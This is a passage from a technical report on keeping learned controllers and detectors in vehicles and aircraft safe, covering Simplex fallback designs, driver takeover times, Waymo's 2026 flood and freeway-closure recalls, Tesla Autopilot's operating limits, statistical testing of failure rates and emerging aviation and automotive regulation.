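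The guarantee also depends on accurate information about the system's state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state, and warn that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone. Simplex is therefore better suited to a learned controller than to a learned detector. If a neural network measures the distance to obstacles and misses one, the decision module will calculate that the road is clear and leave the car at full speed. To catch this error, the system needs an independent sensor or a monitor on the detector.

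Some situations have no safe fallback. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and a robotaxi that stops in traffic may create a new danger. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) say that the freedom Simplex gives the advanced, uncertified controller depends on the size of the region engineers can certify for its backup. Their design for mobile robots has several backup controllers and works out their safe regions during operation, so the robot can switch between backups and leave the advanced controller in charge over a wider range. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they introduced faults. If no available backup can handle a condition, engineers have to exclude that condition from the operating envelope before the vehicle sets out.

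### When control returns

In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is simple, but one false alarm can end a mission. But if the system hands control back too readily, it may switch back and forth between controllers.

Suppose a car at 20 m/s checks every half-second and brakes if it has 60 metres or less to a stationary obstacle. After half a second of braking, it is travelling at 18 m/s with 50.5 metres left. At that speed it needs only 49.5 metres to stop, including the half-second delay. If the system returns control as soon as the braking condition no longer holds, the learned component gets control back at this point. If the component keeps driving at 18 m/s, the next check finds 41.5 metres left and the car brakes again.

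Designers avoid frequent switching by making the rule for returning control to the learned controller stricter. *SOTER* returns control only inside a smaller, safer region, whose boundary must be far enough from the switching boundary to keep switching infrequent. Phan and colleagues propose a similar minimum distance, or simulating the learned controller for a number of steps and returning control only if it would not trigger another switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum time under the backup controller before returning control.

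It is less clear how much the return rule matters for safety. Phan and colleagues argue that it affects only performance, as long as control never returns in a state that would trigger an immediate switch back, because the baseline controller can always take over again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* is more cautious, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. Both can be right, since the first argument holds only if the recoverable region already accounts for every effect of switching, which may be hard to guarantee in a real machine.

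A network that gets control back unchanged may repeat its mistake, so Phan and colleagues retrain it while the baseline controller is in charge. They used a simulated pendulum to compare two ways of learning from dangerous actions. In one, they replaced each dangerous action with the baseline controller's safe action and trained on that. In the other, they kept the dangerous action as a training example with a large penalty, but did not carry it out. They tested each network from 1,000 starting positions. Those trained on the replacements produced a dangerous action in every test, and those trained with penalties produced none. The replacement method had filtered the network's mistakes out of its training data, and the mistakes returned when nothing replaced them.

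### A person as the fallback

The system can ask a person to take over, since people can handle situations that its designers did not foresee, but that person may be doing something else. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews measurements of how long drivers take to regain control of an automated car. The average across studies was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and tended to respond more slowly when doing other activities, especially mentally demanding ones.

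Putting these times into the braking formula, again at 20 m/s and 4 m/s², gives the distance a car needs if it continues at full speed until the driver responds:

| Who responds | Delay | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 0.5 s | 60 m |
| Automatic system | 1 s | 70 m |
| Drivers in the fastest study | 0.69 s | 64 m |
| Drivers on average | 2.72 s | 104 m |
| Drivers in the slowest study | 19.79 s | 446 m |

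With the average driver's delay, the car could stop within 70 metres only if it was travelling at about 55 km/h or less. Many drivers are slower than average, so the average is also a poor basis for design. A handover therefore works best when the system can predict the end of its envelope well in advance, as it can with a mapped motorway exit. It also needs a second fallback for drivers who do not respond, such as stopping in lane, as the truck in the ESPLANADE project does.

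A driver can respond quickly but unsafely, for example by braking within a second without having noticed the lorry behind. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that mental load and understanding of the situation also affect how well drivers take over. Much of the evidence comes from simulators, where researchers can control the timing of each request, but response times in real cars can differ substantially, according to the 2025 review. Ordinary driving is also harder to measure because drivers often take over without any request from the car.

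### When people override refusals

People can also defeat a monitor by ignoring it. If only about 16% of refusals are correct, as in the last section's example, staff have good reason to expect the next one to be false. Some of the Thai nurses, for instance, thought follow-up visits after a refused retinal image were unnecessary.

Suppose staff override a share o of refusals without being able to tell which are correct. The false-alarm rate falls from a to a(1 − o), but the missed-detection rate rises from m to m + (1 − m)o. In the risk-equation example, overriding half the refusals raises missed detections from 10% to 55%. The overall failure rate rises from 0.00035 to about 0.0012, roughly 3.5 times as high, although neither the component nor the monitor has changed.

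A better monitor, or a narrower envelope that excludes difficult cases, can reduce false alarms without letting more bad inputs through. Developers can also make refusals less disruptive. The climate model could refuse half its columns because the physics calculation handled them automatically and nobody was waiting for an answer. But a clinic that sent half its patients to another hospital would soon face pressure to switch the monitor off.

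## Operating limits on driverless cars in service

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, so its operator must decide in advance where and when it may drive. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tightened those limits several times in 2026 after its cars drove into floods and into closed freeway lanes. US law requires the company to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo's filings describe which part of the system failed and what the company did while it worked on a repair.

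### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain fell at San Antonio's airport. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and the current pulled it in. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the car ended up in Salado Creek.

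Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a car that detected flood water it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo defines the defect as the possibility that, on faster roads, its cars may slow but not stop for such water.

The fault lies in the fallback, whose failure rate in the risk equation is e_fb. If the car's only response to a detected flood is to drive into it more slowly, e_fb is nearly as high as e_out, and even a perfect detector would barely reduce the risk.

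Driving on slowly makes sense for a puddle, but a car often cannot tell how deep water is. Any rule for flooded roads therefore has to balance the harm of entering deep water against the harm of stopping unnecessarily. Suppose, for illustration, that the first harm is 500 times the second. The car should then stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 1 in 500. This would make cars stop for many harmless puddles, and a stopped car on a 40 mph road is itself a hazard.

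### Restriction as an interim remedy

Waymo changed its operating envelope the same day. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the times and places in which a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. The restriction covered all 3,791 recalled vehicles. Waymo owns them all, so it did not have to wait for customers to install anything.

The best argument for such a restriction is that engineers can impose it quickly, before they know why the cars fail. Repairs take much longer. Waymo took about six weeks to restrict freeway driving and then finish updating its cars for construction zones, and about six months to finish an update on police hand signals after a crash. Suppose a fleet would meet two dangerous floods a week and engineers need six weeks to repair the software. The cars would meet 12 floods in that time without a restriction, but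 only about one if a restriction kept them away from 90% of floods.

If a robotaxi service stops during a storm, people who would have used it may drive themselves through the storm. Cars that cannot use freeways take longer routes on city streets, with more junctions and pedestrians. The overall benefit of a restriction therefore depends partly on what passengers do instead.

The interim remedy also left the defect in place, so a car that met a flood at a time or place Waymo had not excluded would presumably still slow down and drive into the water. In its 11 May reply to the filing, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA said that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and had to describe one in an amended report. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) calls the April measure a software update, but the filing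 lists only the weather controls and map changes.

### When the trigger comes too late

To apply a weather restriction, an operator needs to know when the conditions for it are met. Waymo told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, official alerts and live conditions, and that it may pause service in intense rain or when flash flooding is possible.

A month after the San Antonio accident, these signals did not keep the cars off flooded streets in Atlanta. One car stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. On 20 May, another drove through flooded roads several times and then stranded its passenger, Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. Waymo said the flooding began before the official flash-flood advisory. It paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin.

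The trigger came late in Atlanta, but Knudsen's ride suggests that the April defect was also still present. The missing advisory would have mattered less if the car had stopped safely at the edge of the water.

A simple formula shows how much a delay matters. Let F be the number of cars in service, λ the number of floods each car meets per hour, L the time between the start of flooding and the order to pause, and D the time the cars then need to get off the road. The number of encounters is

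N = λF(L + D)

With 200 cars, 0.1 floods per car per hour, a 30-minute delay (L) and 15 minutes to clear the streets (D), N is 15. Halving the fleet before the storm reduces N to 7.5. Giving the order 15 minutes before the flooding starts, so that L = −D, reduces N to zero.

An order to pause service that early has to rely on a forecast, which may be a false alarm. If streets flood after only one in five heavy-rain forecasts, four in five pauses will prove unnecessary. When the forecast is uncertain, operators can, for example, keep cars off only the low-lying roads. Waymo told AccuWeather that it was working on limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur.

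### When stopping blocks the road

On 18 November, a storm dropped 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain on central San Francisco. Waymo's service paused at about 11 a.m., according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. By then or soon after, at least five Waymo cars had become stuck on flooded streets, according to a count by Mayor Daniel Lurie in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026).

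A Waymo spokesperson said the company had watched the weather for hours before the storm and reduced the number of cars in service. That lowered F in the formula, but the full pause came too late for the cars that got stuck.

Some of the cars created a different problem from the one in San Antonio. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a street where water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water, as the San Antonio car should have done. This kept it out of the deeper water, but it blocked one of the only lanes that other drivers could still use. Another car, carrying a passenger, stopped at a flooded junction, and Waymo's remote staff took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane.

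When San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets, and the company paused service. A similar but larger failure occurred in April 2026, when at least a hundred taxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

One stopped car is usually a small problem, because traffic can go round it until someone moves it. But a power cut or a storm can stop many cars at once. If each took half an hour of a remote operator's time, like the car at the flooded junction, ten operators would need five hours to move a hundred cars. Meanwhile, the stopped cars could hold up fire engines and ambulances. So e_fb can rise with the number of cars using the fallback at the same time, and testing one car at a time would not reveal this.

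Five days later, with more storms and coastal flooding in the forecast, Waymo stopped service in the Bay Area before the rain, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of discussion with the city, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing early removes the delay and keeps stopped cars out of the way of emergency crews, but makes the interruption longer. The article's only details on the flood defect are the tighter weather limits and Waymo's earlier statement that it was working on further software safeguards.

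### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo took its cars off freeways more than once in 2026, and the difficulty was deciding when to let them back on. Freeways had seemed an easier limit to manage than floods, because they are on the map and an operator can keep its cars off them at any time.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past freeway ramp closure signs in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

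Knowing about planned closures could help a car avoid a closed ramp but would not necessarily stop it from steering between cones. Waymo said that in the May events the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, the car would have entered the zone even if a monitor had correctly detected it, much as the San Antonio car drove into water it had detected.

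Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

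Cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. Using Waymo's new recall documents, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

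California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

These incidents show that installing the June software repair was not enough evidence to reopen freeways safely, though the repair may still have helped. Waymo's filings list 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but the rate depends on how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period, and Waymo expanded its California service area in August. Before it will lift the ban, the state wants Waymo to demonstrate that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according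 to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

### Police hand signals

Waymo filed a recall over the closed lanes on 19 November, along with another over police hand signals. Only the closed-lane problem had an obvious restriction to go with it:

| | June recall: construction zones | November recall: closed freeway lanes | November recall: hand signals |
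|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,871 | 4,488 | 4,488 |
| Events behind it | 13 entries, April and May | 11 entries, October and November | A collision on 8 May |
| Interim restriction | Freeway driving | Freeway driving | None reported |
| Software update | 16 to 29 June | Still in development at filing | Finished on 6 November |

The collision happened at a junction where officers were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-enthusiast site's summary of the filing, reports that the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, then moved forward into another vehicle after passing traffic blocked its view of the officer and the junction looked clear. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, which carries a Reuters report, confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before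 it lost sight of the officer.

The car recognised the officer's signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of view. A monitor that judges each camera image separately could miss this mistake, because the last image may look normal. The system has to store the officer's instruction and keep following it while it still applies.

A map or a weather forecast would not have helped much either. Operators can keep their cars off freeways and often get advance notice of roadworks, but police may start directing traffic at any junction after a crash or a power cut. Waymo would have had to withdraw its cars from city streets to keep them away from every officer while it worked on the update.

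School buses fall in between, since they follow regular routes at regular times. In December 2025, Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus with flashing red lights but drove on before the lights had gone out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists a software update as the remedy, which Waymo had finished installing in November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Keeping the cars off bus routes at the start and end of the school day would have been imperfect, but it could have reduced encounters with buses while regulators checked the update.

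### Waymo's safety record

Despite these failures, Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers when driving without a person at the wheel. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, and nobody was in the car that the San Antonio flood carried away.

Outside analysis supports part of this claim. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but Waymo was also putting many more cars on the road. The newspaper also found that the vast majority of reported incidents caused no injuries. Neither finding compares Waymo with human drivers on the same roads, so neither confirms the 95% or 82% figure.

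Restrictions also affect such comparisons. A company that pauses service in storms keeps dangerous miles out of its record, while human drivers keep driving. Suppose people have one injury crash per million miles in good weather and three in storms, and drive 5% of their miles in storms. Their average is 1.1. A robotaxi that was exactly as safe as people in good weather and parked during every storm would average 1.0 and appear 9% safer. That effect is far too small to explain an 82% reduction, although roads and times of day can also differ. Waymo describes its human benchmarks as statistically comparable.

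Driverless cars can also have a good average safety record despite a serious defect in rare conditions. Floods and closed lanes make up a tiny share of all miles, so even a high failure rate in them would hardly change the average. Restricting the cars in floods is therefore consistent with the claim that they are safer than human drivers on most journeys. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the average whether Waymo has repaired the defect.

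### Limits that only the manual states

Waymo can enforce its restrictions on its cars because it controls the whole fleet. Driver-assistance systems steer and brake while a person supervises, and some manufacturers have relied on that person to observe the operating limits. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The owner's manual recommended Autopilot's steering feature for highways with entry and exit ramps, where traffic doesn't cross. The Florida highway had crossing traffic, but the car let the driver use the feature there.

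The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked them to develop better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. In 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot, again on a road with crossing traffic, hit a lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver was killed. Tesla told the investigators that such limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where to use it.

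Tesla's argument fits the formal division of responsibility, since the driver has to watch the road and intervene. But it relies on the driver both to monitor the system and to take over when it fails. A driver who has used the system for months without trouble may not remember a limit in the manual, or may assume that a road is suitable because Autopilot engages there. Enforcing the limit would also have been easier than detecting a flood, because a stored map can identify roads with crossing traffic.

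The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. In October 2021 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla that it was the only one of six carmakers that had not responded to the board's 2017 recommendations. NHTSA can require recalls. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars and added warnings and checks on drivers' attention, including extra checks away from controlled-access highways. The update did not block drivers from using Autopilot's steering on other roads. In April 2024, after further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy and noted that drivers had to opt in to part of it and could easily switch that part off.

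## Testing how much risk the limits remove

Waymo's freeway recalls show that engineers need better evidence than the fact that a repair was installed. They can get it by measuring the quantities in the risk equation. Measuring some of these takes a few hundred tests, but others depend on conditions that nobody has seen yet.

### Evidence for each quantity

The values in this table come from the invented example used to introduce the equation:

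| Quantity | Value | How engineers can estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases outside the envelope (p_out) | 0.01 | Compare service records with the envelope | Records omit conditions that nobody listed |
| False-alarm rate (a) | 0.05 | Run the monitor on ordinary cases | Few, because ordinary cases are plentiful |
| Failure rate inside (e_in) | 0.0001 | Count failures in labelled trials | Failures are rare, so the count takes many trials |
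| Failure rate outside (e_out) | 0.2 | Run the component without the monitor, in simulation or on a closed track | Finding realistic outside cases |
| Missed-detection rate (m) | 0.1 | Run the monitor on outside cases | Finding realistic outside cases |
| Fallback's failure rate (e_fb) | 0.001 | Test the fallback on refused cases, including many at once | Ordinary conditions are too easy a test |

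To measure e_out, engineers need outside cases that resemble the ones the system will meet, but they can't sample from conditions they haven't thought of. The number of cases is rarely the problem. If e_out is 20%, a test on 1,000 such cases will usually give a figure between 17.5% and 22.5%.

This matters most for m. If the monitor actually missed 20% of outside cases instead of 10%, the overall failure rate R would rise from 0.00035 to 0.00055. Doubling e_in would raise it only to 0.00045.

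The National Academies describe a partial solution in which engineers set aside some known kinds of unfamiliar input, train the monitor on a growing number of the others, and plot how its errors on the reserved kinds change. Extending the curve gives an estimate for kinds nobody has encountered. The estimate is valid only if the known kinds are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment. A monitor that checks a declared envelope is easier to test because engineers know where the limits are. The National Academies recommend that independent teams choose the test cases outside the limits, so that the result does not depend on what one team overlooks.

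### The rule of three

The difficulty with e_in is the number of trials needed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if engineers see no failures in n trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

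To show that a system fails less than once per million hours, engineers need about three million hours of testing without a failure. One car driving day and night would take about 340 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take 125 days. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

A system that only just meets the target will probably fail this test. If its true rate is one failure per million hours, it has a 5% chance of running for three million hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the target.

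The trials also have to be independent. In the example, showing that e_in is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials. A camera that takes 15 images a second produces 30,000 images in 33 minutes, but they may all show the same road in the same light.

Near misses can provide evidence sooner than crashes because they happen more often. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes documents from vehicle regulators, summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recorded driving. The study tested how well simple measurements distinguished crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These indicators suit rear-end collisions better than some of the failures that matter for an operating envelope, such as a robotaxi driving into a closed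 lane without coming close to another vehicle.

### Dividing the envelope into cells

A component can perform well on average and still fail almost every time under one condition. Engineers can look for such conditions by dividing the envelope into cells and testing each separately, but the number of cells grows quickly as parameters are added. Five parameters, such as speed, rain, light, traffic and road type, with four bands each, give 4⁵ = 1,024 cells.

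If 30,000 trials are spread evenly, each cell gets about 29. If none of those 29 fails, the 95% upper limit on that cell's failure rate is about 10%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 in every cell would take about 31 million failure-free trials. With so many cells, some of the 95% limits would probably be wrong by chance, so engineers would need about 100 million failure-free trials to be 95% confident in all of them together.

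Most cells do not need such a strict limit. A cell that covers one case in 100,000 and fails 10% of the time adds only one failure per million cases. The National Academies recommend setting an error-rate target for each scenario, with lower targets where the harm would be worse, and choosing training data to meet those targets.

Testing only pairs of conditions saves much more work. The five parameters have 160 pairs of values, and each test covers ten pairs, so 16 well-chosen tests can cover them all, including high speed in snow.

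The method assumes that no failure needs three conditions together. Suppose a detector fails only on a curve at night in heavy rain. The 16 tests have a one-in-four chance of including that combination. Covering every combination of three values takes 64 tests, still far fewer than 1,024.

Pairwise testing comes from conventional software, where one test is often enough to represent a combination of conditions. A learned component may succeed on one wet curve at night and fail on the next, so engineers need many trials for each of the 16 tested combinations. The results still do not give a failure rate for the other 1,008.

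### From a safety objective to a number of images

Engineers also have to work out what failure rate the learned component must meet. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives one for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system uses a neural network to detect the sign in camera images.

The calculation starts with an earlier safety assessment, which rated a missing warning as minor because the pilot should see the sign anyway. US guidance allows a minor failure about once per 1,000 flight hours. The assessment divided that allowance among the parts of the system, allowing the learned component to miss four signs per 10,000 flights. With an average of two signs per flight, Pai sets the objective at 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

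The network has little time to find the sign. At 30 knots (15.4 m/s), a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to detect the sign from 85 metres, so about 1.2 seconds remain, in which the network examines 12 images. Simple software confirms the sign if at least six of the 12 contain a detection. The system misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If q is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and the images are independent, the chance of missing it altogether is

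P(miss) = Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With q = 0.124, P(miss) equals the objective. Pai requires q to be at most 0.1, which lowers P(miss) to about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that misses one image in ten is therefore good enough, provided its misses are independent.

Pai then works out how many images engineers need to check q. The measured rate may differ from the true one by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, which takes

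n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent images. Pai sets ε to half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, or 0.012, and δ to 0.001, which gives 26,393. The formula makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, so it asks for more images than engineers may need. A normal approximation would bring the number down to about 6,800.

The independence assumption is the weak point, as Pai acknowledges. Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show almost the same scene. If low sun hides one sign in a hundred for the whole approach, and the network misses the others in 9.1% of images, its average miss rate is still 10% per image, so it passes. But the system misses at least one sign in a hundred, which is 50 times the rate set by the objective.

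Pai argues that the requirement is still a valid minimum, and that engineers must verify the finished system with realistic sequences of images. The second point is more important, because the low-sun network meets the per-image requirement but not the objective. Verifying the objective directly would require 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss, according to the rule of three. Pai's calculation also leaves out false warnings, other signs that look similar, and camera faults.

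### When the monitor and the component fail together

A monitor and the component it checks can also fail together, as successive images do, although the risk equation treats their mistakes as independent.

In the example, the monitor misses 10% of outside inputs and reduces risk about sixfold, from an R of 0.0021 without any monitor to 0.00035. If it still misses 10% of outside inputs overall, but 40% of those on which the component fails, the missed-detection term rises from 0.0002 to 0.0008 and R increases to 0.00095. The monitor then reduces risk only about twofold.

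Thick fog could have this effect if the monitor uses the same camera as the component. Suppose fog accounts for a tenth of outside cases. The component always fails in fog, and the monitor, which receives the same grey images, misses 80% of these cases. In the other cases, the component fails on 11% and the monitor misses 2%. The averages over all outside cases are still about 20% and 10%, so separate reports on the component and the monitor would look the same as before, but the monitor now misses 41% of the component's failures.

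Dependence can also help if the component fails mainly on inputs that look very strange, because the monitor may then catch a larger share of failures than its average rate. If it missed only 5% of those failures, risk would fall by a factor of about eight.

In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, a monitor of the detector's internal signals caught a far smaller share of errors under severe noise than on undamaged images, although the detector was wrong much more often under the noise. Under medium frosted-glass blur, a monitor of image properties refused wrong answers less often than correct ones. The calculated correlation between a wrong answer and acceptance by this monitor is about 0.07, compared with 0.5 in the invented example with 40% missed. The experiment cannot show what is typical because it tested only one small detector on synthetic images.

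Engineers can easily measure this dependence for hazards they know about. They run the component and the monitor on the same inputs outside the operating envelope and count how often both fail. Suppose the component fails on 200 of 1,000 such inputs. If the monitor's mistakes were independent of the component's, it would miss about 20 of those failures. In the fog example, it would miss about 80. A monitor that measures visibility with a separate sensor might remove the dependence, but engineers would have to run the same test to find out.

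### Tracing data to the envelope and back

Testing by cell requires engineers to know which recorded cases belong to which conditions. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026), a doctoral research proposal, suggests linking each part of the operational design domain (ODD) to the data and each record back to the ODD.

Developers first describe the ODD in ordinary language and pick out its main dimensions, such as weather and road type. They then write it as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the possible motion of the vehicle, the motion of others around it, and the environment, which might include a minimum light level of 500 lux. Logical rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway. Finally, the developers link every scenario to the records that show it and check three properties:

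- completeness, meaning that the data cover the whole ODD
- sufficient support, meaning that each scenario has a minimum number of records
- distribution of support, meaning that the data represent the ODD without bias

Developers can follow the links from scenarios to records to find gaps they need to fill. They can also follow the links in the other direction to find records that match no scenario, which Rabe proposes removing from the dataset to save computation.

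It may be reasonable to remove records of conditions outside the ODD from training, but testers should keep them. Engineers need these records to measure e_out and m. If the developers delete them altogether, nobody will know how often the component is wrong in such conditions.

According to the proposal's abstract, the process can greatly reduce a dataset while preserving performance, but Rabe lists the tests on three public driving datasets as future work, so no results support this yet. A dataset with no low sun could also pass all three checks if nobody had listed low sun as a dimension.

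### What regulators and standards require

Aviation authorities have traditionally judged software by the rigour of its development process and used numerical failure rates only for hardware. Pai expects them to require both for learned components. In guidance published in March 2024, EASA, the European aviation regulator, proposed linking safety objectives to a model's performance, but according to Pai the guidance does not explain how to derive one from the other.

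EASA also expects developers to use a learned component's ODD when they select its data. In the master's thesis *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, Werner (2025) points out that EASA prescribes no format or method for writing an ODD. Werner adapted the tables in the road standard ISO 34503 and applied them to the same kind of collision-avoidance systems that Christensen and colleagues used.

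In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions for regulators to ask developers. They cover the limits of the system's intended use, how developers selected and labelled the data, whether validation included abnormal and edge cases as well as normal ones, and how the operator will detect data drift after deployment. The questions correspond to most of the quantities in the risk equation, but the paper sets no numerical thresholds for them.

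Regulators are still turning these expectations into rules. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and published a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

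The industry standard meant to supply the details of the process is also unfinished. ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, covers the development and certification of aviation products that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it together, aimed to publish it in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, gives a target date of 31 December 2026. Pai's work has informed the committee, so the standard may adopt a similar approach.

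Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024 as a specification rather than a full standard. It calls for developers to derive safety requirements for AI components, manage their datasets throughout development and use, and support their safety claims with a structured argument. Rabe's complaint that road standards neglect datasets concerns two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

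Rules for automated driving are the furthest along. A United Nations forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which also suits countries that do not, such as the United States. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both apply to systems from level 3 upwards, which do all the driving within a defined ODD. Neither covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot.

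Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. They must also run a safety management system and report on vehicles in service. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely on these measures more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

This approach suits ODDs that differ between manufacturers, and it avoids a fixed test that developers could train a component to pass. But it leaves a lot to each authority's judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same missed-detection rate. In September 2026, the UK reported that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision on how to assess them.

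Experts from several countries began work on such problems in October 2026 and planned to discuss the safety-case provisions in The Hague in December. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and driving through roadworks. Its consultation runs until July 2027.

### Retesting after a change

Evidence from testing applies to one version of the system in one set of conditions. How much engineers have to repeat depends on what changed:

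| Change | What engineers need to test again |
|---|---|
| Wider envelope, same component | The component in the new cells, the monitor's two error rates, and the fallback in the new conditions |
| Retrained component | The component in every cell and outside the envelope, and how often it fails together with the monitor |
| New camera or vehicle | Everything that depends on the images or on how the vehicle moves |
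| Familiar conditions become more or less common | Possibly nothing, if engineers have a failure rate for each cell |
| Something new appears inside the envelope | The component, monitor and fallback in the new situation |

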